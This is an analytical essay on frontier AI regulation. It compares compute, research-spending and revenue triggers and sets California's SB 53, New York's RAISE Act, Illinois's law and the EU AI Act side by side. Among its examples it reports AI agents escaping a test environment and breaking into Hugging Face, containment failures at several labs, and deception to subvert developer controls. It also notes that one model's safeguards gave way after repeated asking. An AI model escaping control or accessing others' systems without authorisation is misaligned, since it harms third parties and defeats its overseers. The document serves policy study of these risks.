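Arnold and Bernardo concede that any fixed number goes out of date, and they think the power to update it may be the most important element of an AI law. SB 1047's final text allowed adjustments only for inflation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, suggests a threshold that would move automatically, staying within one order of magnitude of the highest-compute model at any time. With Grok 4 as that model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, which would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes raising the threshold over time so that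 it affects only a few systems.

Updating the threshold does not solve the problem, though, because a single threshold would have to move in opposite directions. It would have to rise as the biggest training runs grow, to keep the law narrow, and fall as training becomes more efficient, to cover cheap models that match last year's best.

### Measuring compute, and triggers based on danger

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can say exactly what training compute includes. Developers use models to write training data for other models, and the operations spent on that might or might not count. The same is true of training runs that fail and restart. A model that keeps learning after release would blur the line between training and use. If a developer used a covered model to find a more efficient design and then trained a small model with it, a court might have to decide whether the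 small model is covered too. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would have reason to choose whichever interpretation exempted them.

The definition of training compute matters most for models near the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's main run takes 7 × 10^25 operations and later refinement takes 1.5 × 10^25. A failed run and the computing for synthetic data take another 1 × 10^25 each. The total is 8.5 × 10^25 without the last two items and 1.05 × 10^26 with them, so the definition decides whether a 10^26 threshold applies. It would make no difference for a developer at 10^24 or 10^27. Arnold and Bernardo make this fair point in defense of compute, but the firms with the most to gain from staying just under the threshold are also the ones able to do so.

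A second weakness is that the rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain all depend on these figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways a developer can reach frontier capability below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and spending more computing power on each answer. It supports using compute as a first filter for models that deserve attention, but argues that compute cannot govern what happens after training.

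A law could instead take effect when a model shows a dangerous property, such as a persistent tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this approach for now because experts disagree about how to recognize such properties, and because developers would have a reason not to look for them. The public depends heavily on those developers for its knowledge of the risks.

Developers' incentive to avoid testing is a serious problem for a law that relies on danger alone, but it is easier to manage if the law also uses compute. Arnold and Bernardo recommend filtering models first by compute and then by capability tests. If every model above the compute threshold must be tested, a developer gains nothing by not testing, although it could still test badly. Models below the threshold would remain untested, and some of these are now very capable.

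### Risks that do not come from a single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan then describe dangers that a rule about models would not cover even with a perfect trigger. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm poorly and lose it to a foreign government. It might fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. It might also use its best model to trade on financial markets without ever releasing it, and the risk would then depend partly on the firm's other systems and staff.

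One of their examples closely resembles the firm with five business lines and a single cash buffer. A developer has a powerful autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but the danger comes from combining them, and only a rule that covers the whole firm would require anyone to consider that.

The concern about internal activity became less hypothetical in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their closed environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to LawAI, the institute where Arnold and Bernardo work, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) all announced serious containment failures within a few weeks. A law that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late to protect Hugging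 Face.

AISI's place on that list is a problem for the Carnegie proposal, however. AISI is a government body that tests other organizations' models, so a trigger based on spending to develop AI would probably never cover it. A rule that applied to anyone running autonomous agents would cover it.

The list of unreachable risks shows that a law should cover the developer's security, staff and internal use of AI, but it is weaker evidence for any particular trigger. A law could impose those duties on any company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and call the combination a sensible intermediate step. The case for a spending trigger therefore depends on whether spending identifies the right companies better than training compute does.

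### The argument for regulating uses

Supporters of use-based regulation would leave developers free to experiment and apply the law where AI affects people. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that many of the gravest risks arise in training, where users cannot detect or correct them. If a system blackmails its user, rules about how to use it are no help. They also think legislators cannot foresee the uses of a general-purpose technology, and that use-based laws can burden far more people than a law that covers only a few developers. They cite a 2025 Texas bill that might have required a small business to assess its use of social media before advertising a job there.

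That reply works better against a law that regulates *only* uses than against the more careful versions of the argument. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a response to a later post by Ball, accepts that AI is risky and asks where the risk lies. It objects to treating AI as a single object because AI is a system of layers, each open to a different kind of intervention. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes security policy for defining the frontier by inputs, such as training compute and chip performance, because they are easy to measure, rather than by effects in real operations.

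Both criticisms also apply to a spending trigger, since a research budget is another input. They are most persuasive when the harm comes from a particular decision, such as refusing a loan, because the lender makes that decision and can correct it. They are much less persuasive when agents break out of a test that no customer saw. The California report also suggests collecting information from companies that host models, which could publish download and user figures. This would help track models whose developers cannot see how people use them.

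### The comparison with banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that American law tends to regulate firms when products change quickly and regulate products when they do not. Drug rules apply first to a particular drug, which takes years to develop. Once the drug ships, its maker normally cannot do anything that makes it more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is closer to banking, because a developer goes on changing and operating its system after release while attackers look for new ways past its safeguards.

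Ball (2025) had already observed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly. Under a product-based law, someone would have to decide which updates create a new product. The comparison is persuasive on this point and explains why approving each model once before release would not be enough.

The paper is less convincing about which firms to cover. The systemic risk it describes is that one successful attack on a system that hundreds of millions of people and many businesses and agencies rely on would cause failures across the economy. That danger grows with the number of users, but the proposed trigger measures research spending. It would cover a company that spends $2 billion on research and has released nothing, but not one that spends $200 million and runs a service on which half the country's hospitals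 depend. For this risk, the number of users or connected businesses would be a better trigger than a research budget, and closer to the interconnectedness that FSOC examined at AIG and MetLife.

### One billion dollars a year

The paper includes illustrative wording for a statute. A "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work to develop or train models on large and varied data with the stated or foreseeable aim that they perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at around human level or above. A legislature could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine spending with training compute, much as some enacted laws combine compute with revenue.

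Measuring spending avoids several awkward questions that arise with compute. Failed training runs and synthetic data both cost money, so both count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which considers research spending for a different purpose, rates it as highly feasible to measure because companies already track it for budgets and taxes.

But whether the law covers a company can depend on how it counts spending. In another invented example, a company buys $4 billion of chips, uses them 40% of the time for research and the rest to serve customers, and pays its researchers $0.3 billion a year. If the law counts purchases when the company makes them, research spending is 40% of $4 billion plus $0.3 billion, or $1.9 billion. If it spreads the cost of the chips over four years, the figure is 40% of $1 billion plus $0.3 billion, or $0.7 billion, and the company is not covered. Tax and accounting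 rules have standard ways to count such spending, which is an advantage over compute, but the statute still has to choose one.

The authors expect a spending threshold to need fewer changes than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. That seems right for the leading companies. A spending threshold also excludes small companies without a separate exemption, and a regulator with limited expertise has only a handful of firms to understand.

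### What covered developers would have to do

Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open, partly because they may disagree with each other about them. The lightest option they describe would require a developer to disclose its training, safety testing, defenses against insiders and important internal uses of AI. A stricter one would require written plans for managing risk. The next would regulate how the company is run, for example by requiring a chief risk officer who reports to the board or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest is the regime for nuclear power plants, which includes operating licenses, continuous inspection, security clearances and compulsory training. Ball's earlier paper proposed a lighter approach than most of these, in which private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers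 would be protected from liability when customers misused their models.

The range of possible duties is so wide that the proposal is hard to oppose and hard to evaluate. Designation under Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act came with a list of consequences, and MetLife sued largely because of what it expected them to cost. A company cannot estimate the cost of being a covered frontier developer until it knows whether it would have to file a yearly report or host a resident inspector.

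The proposal is most specific about disclosure. A developer would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it was training, storing or running, and which tests it had used to look for them. Between reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a real risk of severe harm. No one would have to define what counts as a new model. Developers would still have an incentive not to look, though a weaker one, because a developer that finds nothing has nothing alarming to report. Requiring developers to describe their tests would partly remedy this, if someone competent reads the descriptions.

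### Splitting up to avoid the threshold

A developer might divide its research among several companies so that none spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with this. Bank regulators treat companies under common control as one group, labor law has a test for businesses that operate as a single enterprise, and bankruptcy courts can merge the estates of related companies. They add that a sham would be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier.

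The reply works for sham separations but not for genuine ones, such as GE Capital's sales and spin-offs, and it does not clearly cover partnerships. If a cloud company supplies $800 million of computing to an independent laboratory that spends $400 million of its own, the two have spent $1.2 billion on one research program, yet neither has passed the threshold. A statute could attribute the computing to the laboratory that uses it, but the sample wording does not.

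### When cheaper developers catch up

Ball and Ramakrishnan take under-coverage more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law covering only the largest spenders would miss many of the developers of dangerous models. They maintain that the leading firms would still need rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for the other developers. A second entity-based regime might work if there were few of them. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation.

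How soon this matters depends largely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Several groups have measured how far they trail the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. They include Epoch, whose findings Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects, and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026). Britain's institute published AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The most recent estimates come from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

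| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, partly with non-public tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |

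Much of the disagreement over how far open models lag behind closed ones comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones, which developers can prepare for. CAISI found the same pattern with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which was about two months behind the leaders by DeepSeek's own figures and about eight by CAISI's. The longer estimates are therefore probably better measures of general ability. There is also no clear trend in the gap. UK AISI measured a narrower gap in cyber skills than the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was still well below the newest closed models.

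Even a model some months behind the leading ones can do damage. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again a few times. After releasing a model's weights, a developer cannot monitor the copies, repair their safeguards or withdraw them. A duty on the developer can therefore affect the decision to publish the weights, but has very little effect afterwards.

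Openness alone does not put a developer outside the Carnegie proposal. Raschka found that the leading American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, and Amazon would presumably exceed the $1 billion threshold easily. The leading open-weight model overall came from Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models. Moonshot's K2.5 needed less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute to reach a similar score, which suggests that a company can stay near the frontier on a much smaller budget. American officials would also struggle to inspect a developer in China, whatever the trigger. The White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk have the same gap, because they reportedly leave out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

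A broader definition would cover more of the developers that trail the leaders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. By every estimate in the table, the leading open-weight models qualify. The paper notes that regulators more often use computing power, revenue or spending, although it cites the compute used in the first stage of training as a proxy that went wrong. A definition based on performance would track capability better than one based on budgets, but companies could dispute the choice of tests, and the number of covered developers could grow quickly.

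Ball and Ramakrishnan put more hope in preparation, including heavy public investment in protecting critical infrastructure. The disclosure duty would help with this by letting defenders use the months before a capability spreads. If developers reported every three months and open-weight models caught up in four, a capability found just after one report could leave defenders only a month's warning. But the lag in the table starts when a closed model becomes public, and developers often have stronger models before that. Requiring them to report on unreleased systems would give defenders more warning, and a firm-wide duty can cover those systems more easily than a rule that applies at release.

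## American laws that apply to large AI developers

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* names the states as California, New York and Illinois. The laws' triggers combine a model's training compute with the revenue of the company that trained it, and none uses the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

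| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; final version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| **In effect** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Who receives the reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
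| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| **Yearly independent audit** | No | No | Yes |

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives the dates for California's law, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives those for the final version of New York's. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide.

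### Whom the laws cover

The three laws use the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a developer cannot avoid the revenue threshold by putting its sales in one subsidiary and its research in another.

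The statutes settle some of the questions about how to count compute. Under the California law, as reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law does not mention failed runs or the computing used to produce synthetic data, so a developer just under the threshold could argue that they do not count. It also requires that the developer itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold, so a small company that adapts someone else's huge model appears to fall outside the law.

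The first version of New York's law was broader. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. It also covered models trained by "knowledge distillation", which uses a frontier model or its output to train a smaller one, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to an article on Mondaq. The amended law drops both cost tests. It also replaces a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test and cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

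Thresholds set in 2025 may soon be out of date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether an outsider could verify that a company meets them. The department can only advise the legislature, much as FSOC can only advise regulators on activities. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

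### What developers must do

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

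A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover security for unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the developer changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. New York's law is similar, but the developer can use a different schedule only if the state's office agrees.

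These duties cover some of the risks that Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a law about models would miss, such as weak security and dangerous internal use, but they apply only to frontier models. If a large developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller model that outperforms its biggest one, the framework and the release report do not have to cover the smaller model. The laws' trigger is partly entity-based, but many of their requirements still depend on each model's training compute.

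"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

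This definition leaves out much of what financial regulators mean by systemic risk. If an AI service that hospitals and banks rely on failed for a week, the losses could exceed $1 billion without any of those three things happening. Small harms spread over many users would not count either, because the threshold applies to one incident. The laws target a disaster caused by one model, which is closer to the failure of a single large firm than to correlated losses among many firms.

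Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and in all three states those penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that ignores its reporting duty therefore faces no fine under these provisions, although in California its employees can sue over retaliation.

New York and Illinois add a form of registration. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of its identity, ownership and contacts. The developer must also pay a share of the new office's costs. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file, and requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed. This is a little like a list of designated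 companies, but no official has to find that a company on it is dangerous.

Under an engrossed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, a developer's auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and see unredacted documents. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

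### Four invented developers

The table below applies the two thresholds to four invented developers. The last two columns show the illustrative Carnegie trigger, which is more than $1 billion a year of research spending, and the trigger ARI proposes, which combines 10^26 operations with at least $100 million of training spending in the past year.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue last year | Research spending (training part) | State laws | Carnegie trigger | ARI trigger |
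|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $10 billion ($4 billion) | All duties | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up | 1.5 × 10^26 | $40 million | $0.4 billion ($0.3 billion) | Basic duties, no main penalties | Not covered | Covered |
| Lab with no product | 2 × 10^26 | None | $3 billion ($1.5 billion) | Basic duties, no main penalties | Covered | Covered |
| Foreign open-weight lab | 6 × 10^24 | $200 million | $0.3 billion ($0.06 billion) | None | Not covered | Not covered |

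Every rule covers the large lab. The revenue test is meant to spare young companies like the start-up the cost of a full compliance program. Whether that is wise depends on why the start-up trained such a large model. If the model is as capable as the large lab's, its safeguards matter just as much, and the state has no framework to check them against.

The state laws work worst for the lab with no product. It spends $3 billion a year on research and may have one of the most capable models in the world, but the laws do not require a framework, summaries of internal risk or an audit from it. It does not even have to publish the basic report, which is due only when a developer releases a model to others. It still has to report critical safety incidents and speak truthfully about catastrophic risk. A controlling owner with large revenues would change this result, because the laws count affiliates'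 revenues, but a minority investor without control would not.

A revenue threshold also takes effect late. If the lab launched a product in March and earned $4 billion by December, it would count as a large developer only from the following January. A research-spending trigger handles this case much better, and the simplest fix would be to cover any frontier developer that exceeds either a revenue or a spending threshold.

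The foreign lab falls outside every rule in the table. Its model was trained with too little compute to meet the thresholds in the state laws or ARI's trigger, whatever the lab's revenue, and its research budget is too small for the Carnegie trigger. New York's original distillation clause might have classed the model as a frontier model if the lab had trained it on an American model's output. But to count as a large developer under the original law, a company also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, and this lab had spent $60 million. An American company that hosts the lab's model for customers would not be a frontier developer either, since it did not train the model. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation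 may be needed at that time".

### The first tests of SB 53

The first two tests of SB 53 both involved OpenAI. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that the company had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI could be fined millions of dollars for a violation, because SB 53 penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

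The second test was the July attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thought this was a mistake. The attack was not covered because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, bodily injury or harm that counts as catastrophic, and the attack caused none of these.

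The fourth category is a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The category excludes behavior in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the company could claim the exclusion. California could answer that the evaluation was designed to test hacking, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. A court might accept either reading, and the classification of such a serious incident should not have depended on so fine a distinction.

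California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued OpenAI on November 16. His office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua (*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone,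 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which apply whatever a company's revenue or training compute. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum fine under SB 53. But the older laws also let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices, return money and give up profits, while SB 53 provides only for fines against a developer. SB 53's duties are explicitly in addition to those under other laws, so it did not prevent Bonta from suing.

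The case doesn't favor either side of the argument over triggers, because OpenAI is the kind of company SB 53 was written for and a spending trigger would have covered it too. The gap was in the law's definition of a reportable incident, which required a level of harm that a serious loss of control did not reach. A better definition would include any case in which a developer's agents gain unauthorized access to someone else's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt.

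### Disclosure compared with bank supervision

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Designation by FSOC brings Federal Reserve supervision, which is much more demanding. The Federal Reserve sets capital and liquidity standards itself, sends examiners to the firm, and can order it to correct any problems they find.

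Under the state laws, each developer writes the standards that it must meet. ARI objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments over the past two years. The penalties also encourage developers to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier for the attorney general to enforce. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" may help, but a detailed framework can still be weak.

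SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports but gives it no power to inspect developers or test models. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small relative to the firms' revenue. It equals 0.005% of the hypothetical large lab's annual revenue. New York placed its office in the department that already supervises banks and insurers, and gave the office power to write rules. That makes New York the most likely of the three to develop something like supervision, though the law doesn't require it to.

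A reasonable argument for starting with disclosure is that a detailed federal standard could entrench the wrong practices. Bank regulators know roughly how much capital protects a bank, but no one has an equally tested measure for a frontier developer. The argument would be stronger if more people saw the disclosures. The laws exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records rules, and the public gets only a yearly report with anonymized totals. Other developers and the operators of critical infrastructure may learn little in time to act.

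ARI's plan would copy the banking model more directly. Federal officials would set minimum standards, and examiners modeled on the Federal Reserve's standing teams at the largest banks would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Accredited private firms might later take over some of the compliance checks, but the government would always judge the frameworks itself. Developers would file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research, and would report any material change within four business days. In an emergency, the government could halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

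The Illinois audit falls between these approaches. It brings an outside auditor into the company once a year, but the auditor checks compliance with requirements that the developer has largely written itself.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have gone beyond what the state laws require by giving outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the resident examiners regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

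OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

METR's staff are only partly comparable to bank examiners. A bank cannot refuse examiners or limit what they look at, and examiners can require it to fix problems, but the law generally keeps their findings confidential. METR's staff can publish what they find, subject to redactions, but they have access only by agreement and cannot make Anthropic or OpenAI do anything. Publication can be a strong sanction against a company that depends on its reputation for safety. It is much weaker if the company can narrow the scope of the work in the next agreement, or if the most important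 finding is also the most confidential.

A law could require access, set its minimum scope, and let a regulator see the parts that the developer redacts, none of which these arrangements do. The engrossed Illinois bill does some of this by letting the attorney general request the auditor's report, but the developer may already have redacted the version the attorney general receives.

### The federal position in late 2026

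The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened an inquiry suggesting it might use its authority to override such laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

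Supporters of federal preemption, which overrides state law, also sought a preemption clause in the annual defense bill. *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, records that 36 attorneys general opposed the clause, and Congress left it out. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law days later, according to the National Law Review.

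The state laws allow for a federal replacement. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California may accept an equivalent federal incident report instead of a state one. The engrossed Illinois bill would accept a federal regime only if it also required independent audits at least roughly as strict. ARI proposes letting developers satisfy a state requirement by complying with a federal rule that covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well, while leaving states free to go further.

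Congress had not passed such a regime by August 2026, when ARI reported that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to take up frontier AI legislation within weeks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, relies on compute alone. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation program before deploying them. The invented start-up and the lab with no product would both be covered if they released their models, but the foreign lab would again be left out. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI objects that these blueprints, like the state laws, would not require safety practices to match the risks.

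The executive branch has also intervened in particular releases. ARI reports that in June 2026 federal officials in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models, and that they asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", and in August it said the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. ARI was campaigning for a statute at the time, and asking a company to delay a release is much weaker than banning it.

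If ARI's account is right, the federal government has not published what triggers its most forceful control over frontier AI. FSOC had to notify MetLife, offer it a hearing and publish its reasons, and it still lost in court because those reasons were poor. A developer that delays a model at the government's request has no comparable decision to challenge, and its competitors cannot tell what would lead the government to ask the same of them.

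## European designations of AI models and technology suppliers

The European Union publishes the trigger for its strictest rules on AI. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws. The EU and the United Kingdom can also each designate technology companies whose failure would disrupt finance, the EU under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK under its critical third parties regime.

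| | EU AI Act | DORA | UK regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is designated** | A model | A firm | A firm, for particular services |
| **Who decides** | The developer, by notifying, or the European Commission | The three EU financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| **Main test** | Training compute, or a judgment about capabilities and reach | How far financial firms depend on the supplier | Whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence |
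| **First chance to object** | With the notification | Within six weeks of being told | Before the Treasury decides |

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread through products built on the model. The definition does not require evidence that one firm's trouble would spread to another.

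### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two routes to systemic-risk designation. A model qualifies automatically if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

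The Act counts compute more broadly than California does. Its recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the law, include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, the last of which SB 53 does not mention. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission still treats a smaller, more efficient variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it was made from met the test.

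A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112*, the second trigger exists because developers allocate computing power well in advance and so know before training ends whether they will meet the threshold. Officials can therefore learn about a model before it is fully trained, much earlier than under a rule that applies at release.

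That works only for a developer that intends to sell in Europe, because the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The invented laboratory with no product, which trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and released nothing, would arguably have no obligations to the Commission. The Act would cover the invented foreign laboratory if Europeans can obtain its model. But its 6 × 10^24 operations are too few to trigger the presumption of systemic risk, so the stricter rules would apply only if the Commission decided to designate the model.

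The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It had not done so by July 2026, when the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus, whose changes are marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 51 unchanged. It mainly postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, which are largely use-based and cover matters such as hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU therefore delayed most of its use-based regulation but kept its model-based regulation on schedule.

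### How a developer can contest the classification

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

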